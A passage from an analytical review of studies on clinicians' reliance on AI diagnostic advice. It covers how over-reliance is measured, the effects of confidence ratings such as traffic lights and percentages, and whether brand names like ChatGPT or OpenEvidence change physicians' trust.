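The share of wrong advice strongly affects whether clinicians appear to improve on the tool. Let *q* be the share of advice that is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate. Under the same assumptions as before,

$$\text{final accuracy} = q(1-u) + (1-q)(1-o).$$

With the rates from the 200-case example, clinicians decide correctly in 62% of cases when half the advice is right, 12 points better than if they accepted all of it. When 95% of the advice is right, they decide correctly in 91% of cases, 4 points worse than if they accepted all of it. A reader would draw opposite conclusions about whether the clinicians' oversight helps, even though they behave identically in both cases.

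Studies need many errors to measure over-reliance precisely, and a tool that is right 95% of the time would make only 10 errors in 200 cases. However, clinicians who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice. Investigators should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, recalculate final accuracy for the tool's expected error rate, and say whether participants knew how often the advice was wrong.

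### Written cases or real patients

Written cases have known correct answers and let investigators give every clinician the same wrong advice without harming patients. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer matters more to them, so written cases may exaggerate over-reliance because no patient is at risk. However, interruptions and fatigue on a real ward could increase over-reliance, which written cases would miss.

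Investigators can't ethically insert wrong advice into the care of real patients, so they must wait for the tool to make its own errors. The true diagnosis may arrive weeks later or never, and it may be missing most often for patients who went home without tests. A sensible approach is to use written cases first to find out which kinds of errors clinicians miss, then log decisions during supervised use to see whether clinicians miss the same kinds.

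### When clinicians see the advice

If clinicians answer before they see the advice, investigators can tell what the advice changed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that they can then compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the clinician's own answers and the tool's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used this order. But committing to an answer first may make clinicians think harder or defend their first idea, and many products show advice before the clinician has reached an answer.

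If a product works that way, the study can randomly assign clinicians to see advice immediately, after giving a first answer, or not at all. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both led to better diagnosis than conventional resources. To isolate the effect of a confidence rating or a product's name, the study also needs to randomly assign clinicians to see the same advice with or without it.

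### Clustering by clinician

Two hundred decisions by ten clinicians provide less information than one decision each by 200 clinicians, because some people habitually trust advice and others habitually doubt it. A standard approximation for the effective number of decisions is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where *N* is the number of decisions, *m* is the number per clinician, and *ρ* measures how similar one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If ten clinicians each saw four of the 40 wrong recommendations and *ρ* was 0.3, the 40 decisions would count as about 21. The 95% confidence interval for over-reliance would widen from 55–82% to about 49–85%.

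The physician study with 736 responses resampled whole physicians instead of single responses, to account for correlation among each physician's responses. The Dokkyo paper describes no such adjustment. Even with 736 responses, the physician study's interval for relative self-reliance was wide, from 51% to 78%, because that measure uses only cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong.

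Judgments also cluster by case. At Dokkyo, the 100 judgments of bad lists came from ten physicians looking at the same ten lists, so one or two unusually convincing lists could have shifted the result considerably. Adding physicians would not solve this. A study that aims to describe a tool's errors in general needs many different errors as well as many clinicians.

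## How clinicians respond to confidence ratings

Clinicians tend to become more cautious when a system shows low confidence, but few experiments have tested confidence ratings of a language model's advice. The best evidence on these ratings comes from a randomized trial in which physicians reasoned somewhat better when ChatGPT's advice came with a traffic light and an accuracy figure. Most of the other experiments used advice that researchers had scripted, or image classifiers, which sort scans into categories such as benign and malignant.

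### Wrong advice without a warning

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference materials. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted unmarked errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

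Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians offered faulty recommendations never saw the errors.

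The paper attributes the difference to automation bias, but the trial's design does not isolate that effect. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, so physicians given faulty recommendations were exposed to errors and also lost useful help. A physician who ignored the bad advice and worked alone might still have scored below a colleague with good advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from following errors.

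The average score for the top diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1% of the available points. MedPath, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. A physician who gave a reasonable alternative in every case would therefore score 50% without getting any case fully right.

### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

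*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by the same team, which randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two warning cues. One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, intended to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a numeric rating and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average rating from three language models. Both groups had the same six cases, and the advice for three of them contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice.

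According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registration, the team planned to set the light by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning would stay on the screen even when the light was green.

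Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval ranges from a negligible benefit to one about as large as the loss in the 2025 trial.

Physicians could score higher without changing their final diagnosis, because they also earned points for plausible alternative diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps, according to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration. The 7.6-point gain therefore does not measure how much less often they followed wrong advice. It also averages cases with right and wrong advice. A gain of 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice and no change on the others would produce roughly this average, but so would a gain of 20 points on those three and a loss of 5 on the others. Such a loss would mean that the cues had also made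 physicians doubt good advice.

The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the coloured light helped, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. The figure could have prompted physicians to check everything more carefully, or the light could have shown them where to look. Testing this would take two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light. The answer matters to a hospital because a fixed sentence about accuracy is easy to add, while a light requires three extra model ratings for every answer. A further group with randomly coloured lights would show whether physicians used the information in the light or became more careful just because they saw a light.

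The trial also does not test self-reported confidence. Two of the three planned raters had not written the advice. The third, GPT-5.1, had written the original recommendations, but in the faulty cases it rated text that the researchers had altered. This may have made the errors unusually easy to detect. A model that would have diagnosed a bleed can easily detect the error when someone has replaced "bleed" with "migraine" in its answer. When a model makes the mistake itself, it is more likely to rate the answer highly, and other models may make the same mistake.

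Neither the abstract nor the registration gives the colours that appeared beside the three faulty recommendations. If all three were red and the sound recommendations were orange, physicians had an almost perfect warning and still gained only 7.6 points. If some faulty recommendations were orange, the light was a weaker guide, and the benchmark figure may have contributed more to the gain. The team planned to analyse its results by colour, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

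### Wrong risk estimates in breast imaging

A rating can also mislead clinicians when it is part of wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had 20 radiology residents in Türkiye read 15 fictional breast scan reports written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Each report included a written interpretation and the line "AI estimated malignancy risk", followed by a percentage. Two radiologists reviewed every case and planned a right and a wrong version of the estimate, which differed by a median of 41 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

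Residents chose the correct management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Nearly all of the difference came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy was 77.3% with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

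The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. Early-stage residents noticed that something was wrong with some estimates but often did not act on it. Even when residents put a scan in the correct category of suspicion, they chose the plan that matched the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

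A risk estimate differs from stated confidence. A cancer risk of 2% can express near-certainty that a lump is harmless, while a risk of 50% expresses the most doubt. The estimates in this experiment were also planned as part of the cases and did not measure what ChatGPT knew. The study therefore shows how residents respond to a number attributed to AI, but not how often a real model would give a misleading one. It also had no comparison group that saw no estimates, so it can't show how much the right estimates helped or how much the wrong ones hurt.

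### How physicians judge advice without a rating

Physicians would have less need for an accuracy figure if they could recognise a capable model from its answers. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by language models and some by physicians. The researchers combined these judgments into a score for how capable each model seemed and compared it with the model's performance on medical benchmarks. Models with better benchmark results generally seemed more capable, but the gains in perceived capability shrank as benchmark results improved.

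Physicians may therefore struggle to see the difference between a good model and a slightly better one. Alternatively, higher benchmark scores may stop reflecting improvements in the kind of clinical reasoning that physicians value. The first explanation is a reason to show physicians an accuracy figure, as Qazi's team did. The second is a reason to measure accuracy on the hospital's own cases, because the benchmark figure could overstate the model's usefulness.

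Visible reasoning can also affect trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without access to tools such as clinical calculators and literature search. The version with tools is called "agentic" because it chooses and uses them while it works. Three physicians judged the reasoning on 315 cases and preferred the agentic version in 265 (84%). The 89.57% in the abstract refers only to the 115 treatment cases, where they preferred it 103 times.

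The physicians preferred the agentic version's final answers less often than its reasoning. When they ranked final answers from the two versions and GPT-4o, they put the agentic answer first in 154 of 315 cases (49%). Part of the drop is due to their choosing among three answers instead of two. Only three physicians took part, so the percentages may largely reflect their individual preferences.

Yan and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes ranked a wrong agentic answer first, which they counted as over-reliance. This measure can overstate over-reliance, because physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. The comparison did not involve a confidence rating, but it is still relevant to ratings because a hospital that adds visible reasoning and a rating together will not know which one changed its clinicians' behaviour.

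### Confidence ratings from image classifiers

An image classifier computes a probability for each category directly, whereas a language model generates its stated confidence as text. Clinicians may respond similarly to both kinds of percentage, but the experiments with classifiers can't show whether the reliability of a language model's rating justifies that response.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images. Participants first worked alone, then received a classifier's diagnosis without a rating, and in later stages also saw its probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumour and a malignant tumour. The researchers called a rating low if the highest probability was under 90%, and high otherwise. The classifier was 81%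 accurate overall.

When the rating was low, participants trusted the advice less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no rating. Trust and agreement each fell by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. High ratings did not significantly change trust, agreement or decision time. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase in the results table is only 0.10 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.17).

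The paper's other warning, that high confidence ratings reduced diagnostic accuracy, is also uncertain. In its table, accuracy fell by a significant 1.5 percentage points with high ratings and by a non-significant 8.7 points with low ones. For both results to be correct, the uncertainty would have to be about 30 times larger for low ratings than for high ones, although the two are similar for the other outcomes. Swapping either the estimates or the p-values would make the uncertainties nearly equal, so one of these pairs may have been switched by mistake. High confidence reduced accuracy by 8.7 points if the estimates were switched, but made no clear difference if the p-values were.

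Participants may also have slowed down because the images that received low probabilities from the classifier were harder for people to judge. All participants completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Showing the same image with a high rating to some clinicians and a low rating to others would separate the effect of the rating from that of the image.

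In another experiment, 20 Dutch radiologists each assessed seven chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*). After the radiologists had read a scan themselves, a classifier marked suspicious nodules and showed its confidence as a number and as a low, medium or high bar.

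After seeing the advice, the radiologists changed their estimate of the cancer risk in 32 of the 140 assessments and their follow-up recommendation in only 12. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed more often, in 82 assessments, and mostly increased. When they changed an assessment, they usually reported more nodules, estimated a higher risk or recommended earlier follow-up. All seven scans came from patients with lung cancer, so greater suspicion was more likely to be right than in ordinary practice. Every radiologist saw the confidence display, so the study cannot show how much the rating contributed to these changes.

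### Weighing a displayed probability against one's own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw a classifier's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the probabilities did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the classifier's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated it as independent evidence even though the two overlapped.

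A hypothetical version of the headache case shows why overlap matters. Suppose 10% of patients with this presentation have a bleed. The physician's assessment raises her estimate to 30%, and a well-calibrated tool also gives 30%. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 30% is 3 to 7, so each assessment multiplies the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. If the two assessments used completely independent evidence, she could combine them:

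$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{27}{7} \times \frac{27}{7} \approx 1.65, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1.65}{1 + 1.65} \approx 62\%$$

If the physician and the tool relied on exactly the same evidence, the tool would add nothing and the probability would remain 30%. The right probability usually lies between 30% and the figure for fully independent evidence, but the display does not show where. With a chatbot, the evidence will often overlap heavily because the model works from the history that the physician typed. Its agreement should therefore raise her confidence less than agreement from a colleague who had examined the patient separately.

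### Number, words or colour

The format of a confidence rating can affect how clinicians interpret it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied 184 members of the public who solved logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers described the AI's confidence in words because people interpret the same percentage differently. Some earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

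| Study | Source of the advice | Rating shown | When participants saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors | Benchmark accuracy, number and traffic light | When they opened the advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Fictional cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo | Cancer risk as a percentage | With the case |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Image classifier | Probability of each category | With the image |
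| Ewals and colleagues | Image classifier | Number and a low, medium or high bar | After their own reading |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Simulated AI, members of the public | Slightly, moderately or highly confident | After their own answer |

These studies show some of the problems with numbers, words and colours, but not which works best, because none of them randomly assigned clinicians to different formats.

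Verbal confidence labels can mislead clinicians about the probability they represent. In the lung nodule experiment, "high" confidence that a nodule was malignant corresponded to a 38% chance that it was, and "low" confidence to a 25% chance. When the classifier called a nodule benign, even "low" confidence meant a 94% chance that it was right. The labels made sense within each category, but a radiologist who saw only the word "high" could easily overestimate the risk of cancer. Showing the number beside the confidence bar made this less likely.

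Percentages may make the system seem more precise than it is, so a hospital that shows them should first recalibrate them on local cases. Expressing confidence in words that match the system's measured reliability can also help, as Steyvers and colleagues found with members of the public.

Colours are quick to read, but they group very different answers together, and their value depends on where the designer sets the boundaries. Suppose a hospital applied the registered rule for Qazi's light to the earlier example of 100 answers, of which 74 were right. The benchmark would be 74%, so the 10 answers rated 60% would be red and the 90 rated 85% or 95% would be orange. Five of the red answers and 21 of the orange ones would be wrong. Red would be a useful warning, but about four-fifths of the errors would be orange. The rule compares the models' confidence with ChatGPT's accuracy, so overconfident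 ratings push doubtful answers above the boundary.

The hospital could instead set the colours by measured error rates and show those rates. A physician would learn more from "About one in four of these answers was wrong" than from an orange circle, and could then decide whether that risk is acceptable for a routine migraine or for an abrupt headache.

### Before or after the clinician's own answer

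A rating that appears with the advice can influence how thoroughly a physician examines the case. If "migraine, 95%" is on the screen when she starts, she may stop asking questions before she learns how quickly the pain began. If she records her own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, she has considered the case without that influence, and a disagreement gives her a specific reason to look again. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that several studies recommend this order.

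But answering first does not protect people from confident errors. All the puzzle solvers in Fregosi's study gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and wrong advice with high confidence still made them less accurate. They had little basis for resisting it, since pilot participants solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. Radiologists in Ewals's study also read each scan first and seldom changed their follow-up recommendations after seeing the classifier's output, but no comparison group saw the output immediately. The two studies used different tasks and people, so comparing them cannot show whether it is better to answer before or after seeing the advice.

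The registered display in Qazi's trial put the benchmark accuracy above the recommendation and the case-specific light below the accuracy figure. Physicians who opened the panel therefore saw a general warning before reading the advice. This order is sensible because the benchmark accuracy does not suggest a particular diagnosis. A product could show that figure from the start but hold back the recommendation and its rating until the physician has entered a diagnosis. This extra step takes time, so a hospital might require it only for presentations in which a missed diagnosis is dangerous.

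### When the light is green and the advice is wrong

Fregosi and colleagues tested the effect of misleading confidence ratings. Their simulated AI answered 10 of 20 puzzles correctly. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was moderate on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with the matching ratings but by only 2 with the reversed ones. They call the matching ratings "calibrated", but the experiment varied something closer to discrimination, since the ratings separated right advice from wrong.

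Stated confidence also affected how people treated right advice. An index comparing how often they harmfully rejected it with how often they helpfully accepted it was 0.54 when the AI stated high confidence and 6.29 when it stated low confidence. The corresponding index for wrongly accepting bad advice was 0.46 at high confidence and 0.14 at low confidence. Stating low confidence in right advice can therefore do considerable harm, especially if the clinician could not have reached the right answer alone. The puzzles differed between conditions, so some of these gaps may be due to puzzle difficulty.

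In the breast imaging simulation, when a scan showed cancer, early-stage residents chose the right management in 92% of cases if the AI's risk estimate was correct, but in 48% if it was falsely reassuring. Advanced residents chose correctly in 88% and 96% of these cases, respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Each percentage is based on only 25 decisions, but the drop among early-stage residents is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

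A confidence light can reduce the number of errors a physician misses overall while making her more likely to miss errors in answers marked green. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example shows a green light for the 60 answers rated 95%, and the physician checks only the other 40. She misses 12 errors, all under green lights. If she had checked 40 answers at random, she would have missed about 16 errors, but only about 7 of them under green lights. If the 12 include the bleeds that looked most like migraine, the patients with the most dangerous errors may be worse off even though she misses fewer errors in total.

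Qazi's rule gives a green light only when all three models give a rating of 100%, so a green light on a wrong answer is unlikely. The trial therefore probably provides little evidence about how physicians respond to such an error. Such a strict rule may also make nearly every light orange or red, and clinicians who see the same warning on most answers could learn to ignore it. Before using a green light, a hospital should measure how often green answers are wrong, both overall and separately for dangerous conditions. Random checks of some green answers would help it notice if the error rate later rises.

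### Training clinicians to use the ratings

Training can improve clinicians' understanding of a system without changing how they use its advice. The radiologists in Ewals's study completed one of two tutorials before reading the seven test scans. Both tutorials used three example scans to show what the classifier could do and where it had failed, including nodules it had missed and harmless findings it had marked as suspicious. One tutorial also included questions, with feedback on the answers. Both improved the radiologists' understanding of the system, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments after seeing its advice. Every radiologist received a tutorial, so the study cannot show whether either one helped them use the advice better.

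In Qazi's 2025 trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did substantially worse when they received faulty advice. The trial can't show how much worse they would have done without the training, because all of them had completed it. According to its registration, the later trial also required at least 10 hours of training, so the benefit of its cues may not extend to untrained clinicians. Those clinicians might gain more from a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or they might misunderstand the light.

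Clinical experience appears to help clinicians resist wrong estimates more than knowledge of AI does, at least in the breast imaging simulation. The odds that advanced residents followed a wrong estimate were about a tenth of those for early-stage residents. However, the researchers did not randomly assign experience, and the advanced group differed in both years of practice and specialised training. Experience in one field may also offer little protection in another, and physicians often use general chatbots for questions outside their specialty.

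Warnings about overconfidence can also make people less likely to follow correct advice, as Li and colleagues found with members of the public. Clinicians' training should therefore include practice cases followed by feedback, including some where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and some where it gives a correct answer with low confidence. Hospitals should then test clinicians on new cases and compare how often they follow correct and incorrect advice, because a quiz about the tool would show only whether they had understood the training.

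## Whether brand names and source labels change clinicians' trust

A screen that shows a physician "migraine, 90% confident" usually also shows where the answer came from. The label may be just "AI", or it may be the name ChatGPT or OpenEvidence with a journal's logo underneath. These source cues could affect whether the physician believes the 90%, even though they contain no information about the patient.

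Following a source cue is sometimes reasonable. If one product has been right more often than another on similar cases, a physician with no other information should trust its answers more. The cue does harm when a product's reputation is better than its accuracy, or when a familiar name leads her to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

Source labels can distinguish AI from a human, one model from another, or a medical product from a general chatbot. They can also make advice seem more authoritative by naming a journal or a professional title. Researchers have mostly studied the contrast between AI and humans, often with members of the public instead of clinicians.

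### "AI" against "human"

Members of the public rate medical advice lower when they believe AI helped write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants all read the same advice to patients in written scenarios, but the label named the source as an AI, a physician, or a physician working with AI. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. The label made little difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*.

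HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* describes a Duke University survey of 1,455 patients, who preferred messages written by AI when they did not know the author. When told that an algorithm had drafted the message, they preferred the human version. The differences were small, and more than 75% were satisfied whether AI or a human had written the message. A study that compares labelled AI advice with labelled human advice can therefore find no difference even though the label matters, because better text from the AI may offset the label's effect.

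Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI Say*, gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians in internal and emergency medicine did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had, so the radiologists' lower opinion of advice labelled as AI evidently did not protect them from its errors.

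*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates "regardless of the perceived source". This agrees with what Gaube's team found for internists. Adoption is also a more useful measure than a quality rating. But "perceived source" could mean either a label that the researchers assigned at random or the physicians' own guess about who wrote the advice. If it was a guess, physicians may have attributed the advice they liked to a specialist, and the comparison would be weak evidence about labels. Before hospitals can use the finding, they also need separate results for right and wrong advice, because equal adoption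 is reassuring only if physicians reject the errors.

### One model's name against another's

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel rated models' answers with and without knowing the source. In the first stage, each physician put five real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers, knowing which model had generated them. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four unlabelled answers to each. Researchers had generated three with the same models and written the fourth themselves after a manual literature search. Median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

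This result does not rule out an effect of names, because the stages also differed in other ways. The second stage used different questions. In the first stage, the physicians ran the conversations themselves and could ask up to ten questions per dilemma, while in the second they received finished answers in a standard format. Running the conversations might have raised their satisfaction while seeing the model's name lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out.

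Hiding the source mainly kept the physicians from knowing the model's name. They still knew that a human had written one of the four answers in each set, so they could assume that any particular answer probably came from a model.

Five physicians are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of about half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of one point. But that calculation assumes matched pairs of answers, and the two stages used different dilemmas. It also doesn't account for each physician supplying a fifth of the ratings.

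Being satisfied with an answer is also different from relying on it. The physicians' satisfaction scores did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited, and the researchers warn against using satisfaction to validate decision support.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* came closer to isolating the effect of a name, in an experiment with the public. It attributed health advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one part of the experiment, the source had small but statistically clear effects, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it. These figures cover all three sources together, so they do not show that "AI nurse" and "ChatGPT" differed. Even if they did, the difference could be due to the professional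 title in one label or the brand name in the other.

### Medical products and general chatbots

Clinicians may trust a product more because it was made for medicine or because they have used it for years. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, includes a randomized trial in which 121 telehealth providers assessed patients for strep throat. Trust averaged 4.95 for the Centor score, a familiar checklist, compared with 4.65 and 4.62 for two AI displays. The differences are small, and the displays differed from the checklist in content as well as name.

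A trial registered by Montefiore Medical Center is more relevant to chatbots because it compares internal medicine physicians who use OpenEvidence with others who use GPT-4. It should help a hospital choose between the two products, but it can't isolate the effect of the name either, because the tools will give different answers.

Whether a medical product deserves more trust is a separate question, which researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York tried to answer in 2026. Their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of a widely used medical reference, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), the study used 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 conversation-based questions from OpenAI's HealthBench,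 and 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT.

The general models did better on all three. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. Twelve practising US clinicians scored the answers to the physicians' own questions without knowing which system had produced them, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. This matters because a grader who saw "OpenEvidence" above an answer might have scored it differently.

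OpenEvidence objected that the tests were contaminated, meaning that the general models may have learned published questions and answers during training. It also alleged a conflict of interest, because NYU doctors were developing their own clinical language model. It criticised the researchers for not explaining how they chose the 100 physician questions. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, argued that a test designed by an AI company can favour that company's model. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, made the same point about HealthBench and added that language models grade the answers and tend to give higher scores to those that resemble their own.

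Contamination is a serious problem for the multiple-choice questions and HealthBench, which are public, but it can't easily explain the results on the physicians' questions, which were not public. A bias towards OpenAI could explain GPT's lead on HealthBench, but it doesn't readily explain why Gemini and Claude also beat OpenEvidence there by more than 14 points. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss, because all 100 of the physicians' questions came from physicians who were using a general model. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Palmer that these questions tended to be short.

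A new comparison using different questions had the opposite result. OpenEvidence invited another group of researchers to run it three days after the NYU paper appeared. In their preprint, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy. OpenEvidence had supplied the questions, more than 600 from its own users, and they were much longer than those in the NYU study. Feng suggested that the choice of questions and the scoring method might explain the disagreement.

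A third comparison, a preprint from a research network called ARISE, used questions from real consultations that doctors had sent to specialists, and measured how often the answers could seriously harm a patient. Four clinical products, including OpenEvidence and Doximity's chatbot, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of the potential harm came from leaving out a critical recommendation. The clinical products did better on an outcome that physicians care about, but the differences among the four could be due to chance, so the comparison does not show which of them is best.

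A physician therefore can't infer from the word "medical" or from a well-known name that a product will be more accurate on her question. These comparisons also don't show whether one product's "90%" is more reliable than another's, since a more accurate product can still be badly overconfident. A hospital has to test the reliability of stated confidence separately for each product it is considering.

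Physicians' choices do not seem to follow measured performance closely. In a trial within the ARISE study, some physicians could use any tool they liked. OpenEvidence was the most popular language model and none of them chose Doximity's, according to Palmer, although the two products' rates of severe error did not differ significantly. Trust could explain this, but so could habit, price or easy access.

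Nadler told Palmer that doctors judge the product for themselves by starting with questions they can already answer, using the replies to decide how far to trust it, and then branching out. This is a sensible way to begin, but it tests the product where the physician needs it least. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study of OpenEvidence use in which about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. A surgeon who has confirmed that a chatbot is reliable on hernias knows little about its reliability on headaches, where she is less able to recognise a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which also provided the data.

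### Journal logos and other borrowed authority

*Are You Falling for AI's Journal Halo Effect?*, an opinion essay in Doximity's Op-Med, describes physicians who trust an AI answer more when the screen shows a prestigious journal's logo. The author reports seeing this regularly among colleagues but gives no data. Doximity competes with OpenEvidence, whose agreement with the JAMA journals is the kind of partnership the essay criticizes. An editor's note below the essay promotes Doximity's own chatbot.

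The essay's main argument is sound regardless of who published it. A journal's reviewers check the papers it publishes, but not the summary a model generates from fragments of them. The model can retrieve the wrong paper or apply a finding to the wrong kind of patient. But the essay goes too far in claiming that a partnership provides no evidence about accuracy. Access to full articles could improve a product's answers on average, and a hospital could test this by comparing answers with and without that access. Even if accuracy improved, the same logo would appear beside right and wrong answers, so it could not help the physician tell them apart.

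The closest evidence from clinicians is about citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, citations made physicians more willing to follow both right and wrong advice. A logo could have a similar effect, and it gives physicians less to check than a citation, which leads to a particular paper.

Some products now add their own quality marks. In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which automatically gives an answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. Doximity's PeerCheck has specialists review some of its AI-generated answers. Both provide more information than a logo, but physicians could mistake either for a confidence rating. Suppose the chatbot answers "migraine" and recommends a drug that large trials support. The evidence for the drug could get an A even if the woman has a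 bleed, because the grade describes research on migraine, not the chance that she has it. A specialist-review badge would be similarly misleading if the specialists had reviewed other answers but not the one about her.

### An experiment that varies only the name

None of these studies gave clinicians the same answer under different product names. To test whether a brand changes how clinicians respond to stated confidence, researchers would have to keep the answer and its confidence rating fixed and change only the name.

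A study could test the effect of brand names by having physicians read written cases, record their own diagnosis, and then see an answer marked "90% confident". One group would see the answer under the name of a general chatbot, another under the name of a medical product, and a third under an invented name. The wording, citations, layout and confidence rating would be identical. A journal logo or a professional title would need its own comparison, because if it were added along with the medical product's name, either could explain any difference between the groups.

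The study must include some wrong answers, because if every answer were right, greater trust in a familiar name could only improve the results, and the study couldn't detect any harm. The main outcome would be how often physicians accept wrong answers, but the researchers should also report how often physicians accept right ones, as in the table of four outcomes for measuring reliance.

Suppose the medical product's name increases acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 5. If rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right diagnosis, and *q* is the share of answers that are right, the change in physicians' accuracy is

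$$0.05q - 0.15(1-q),$$

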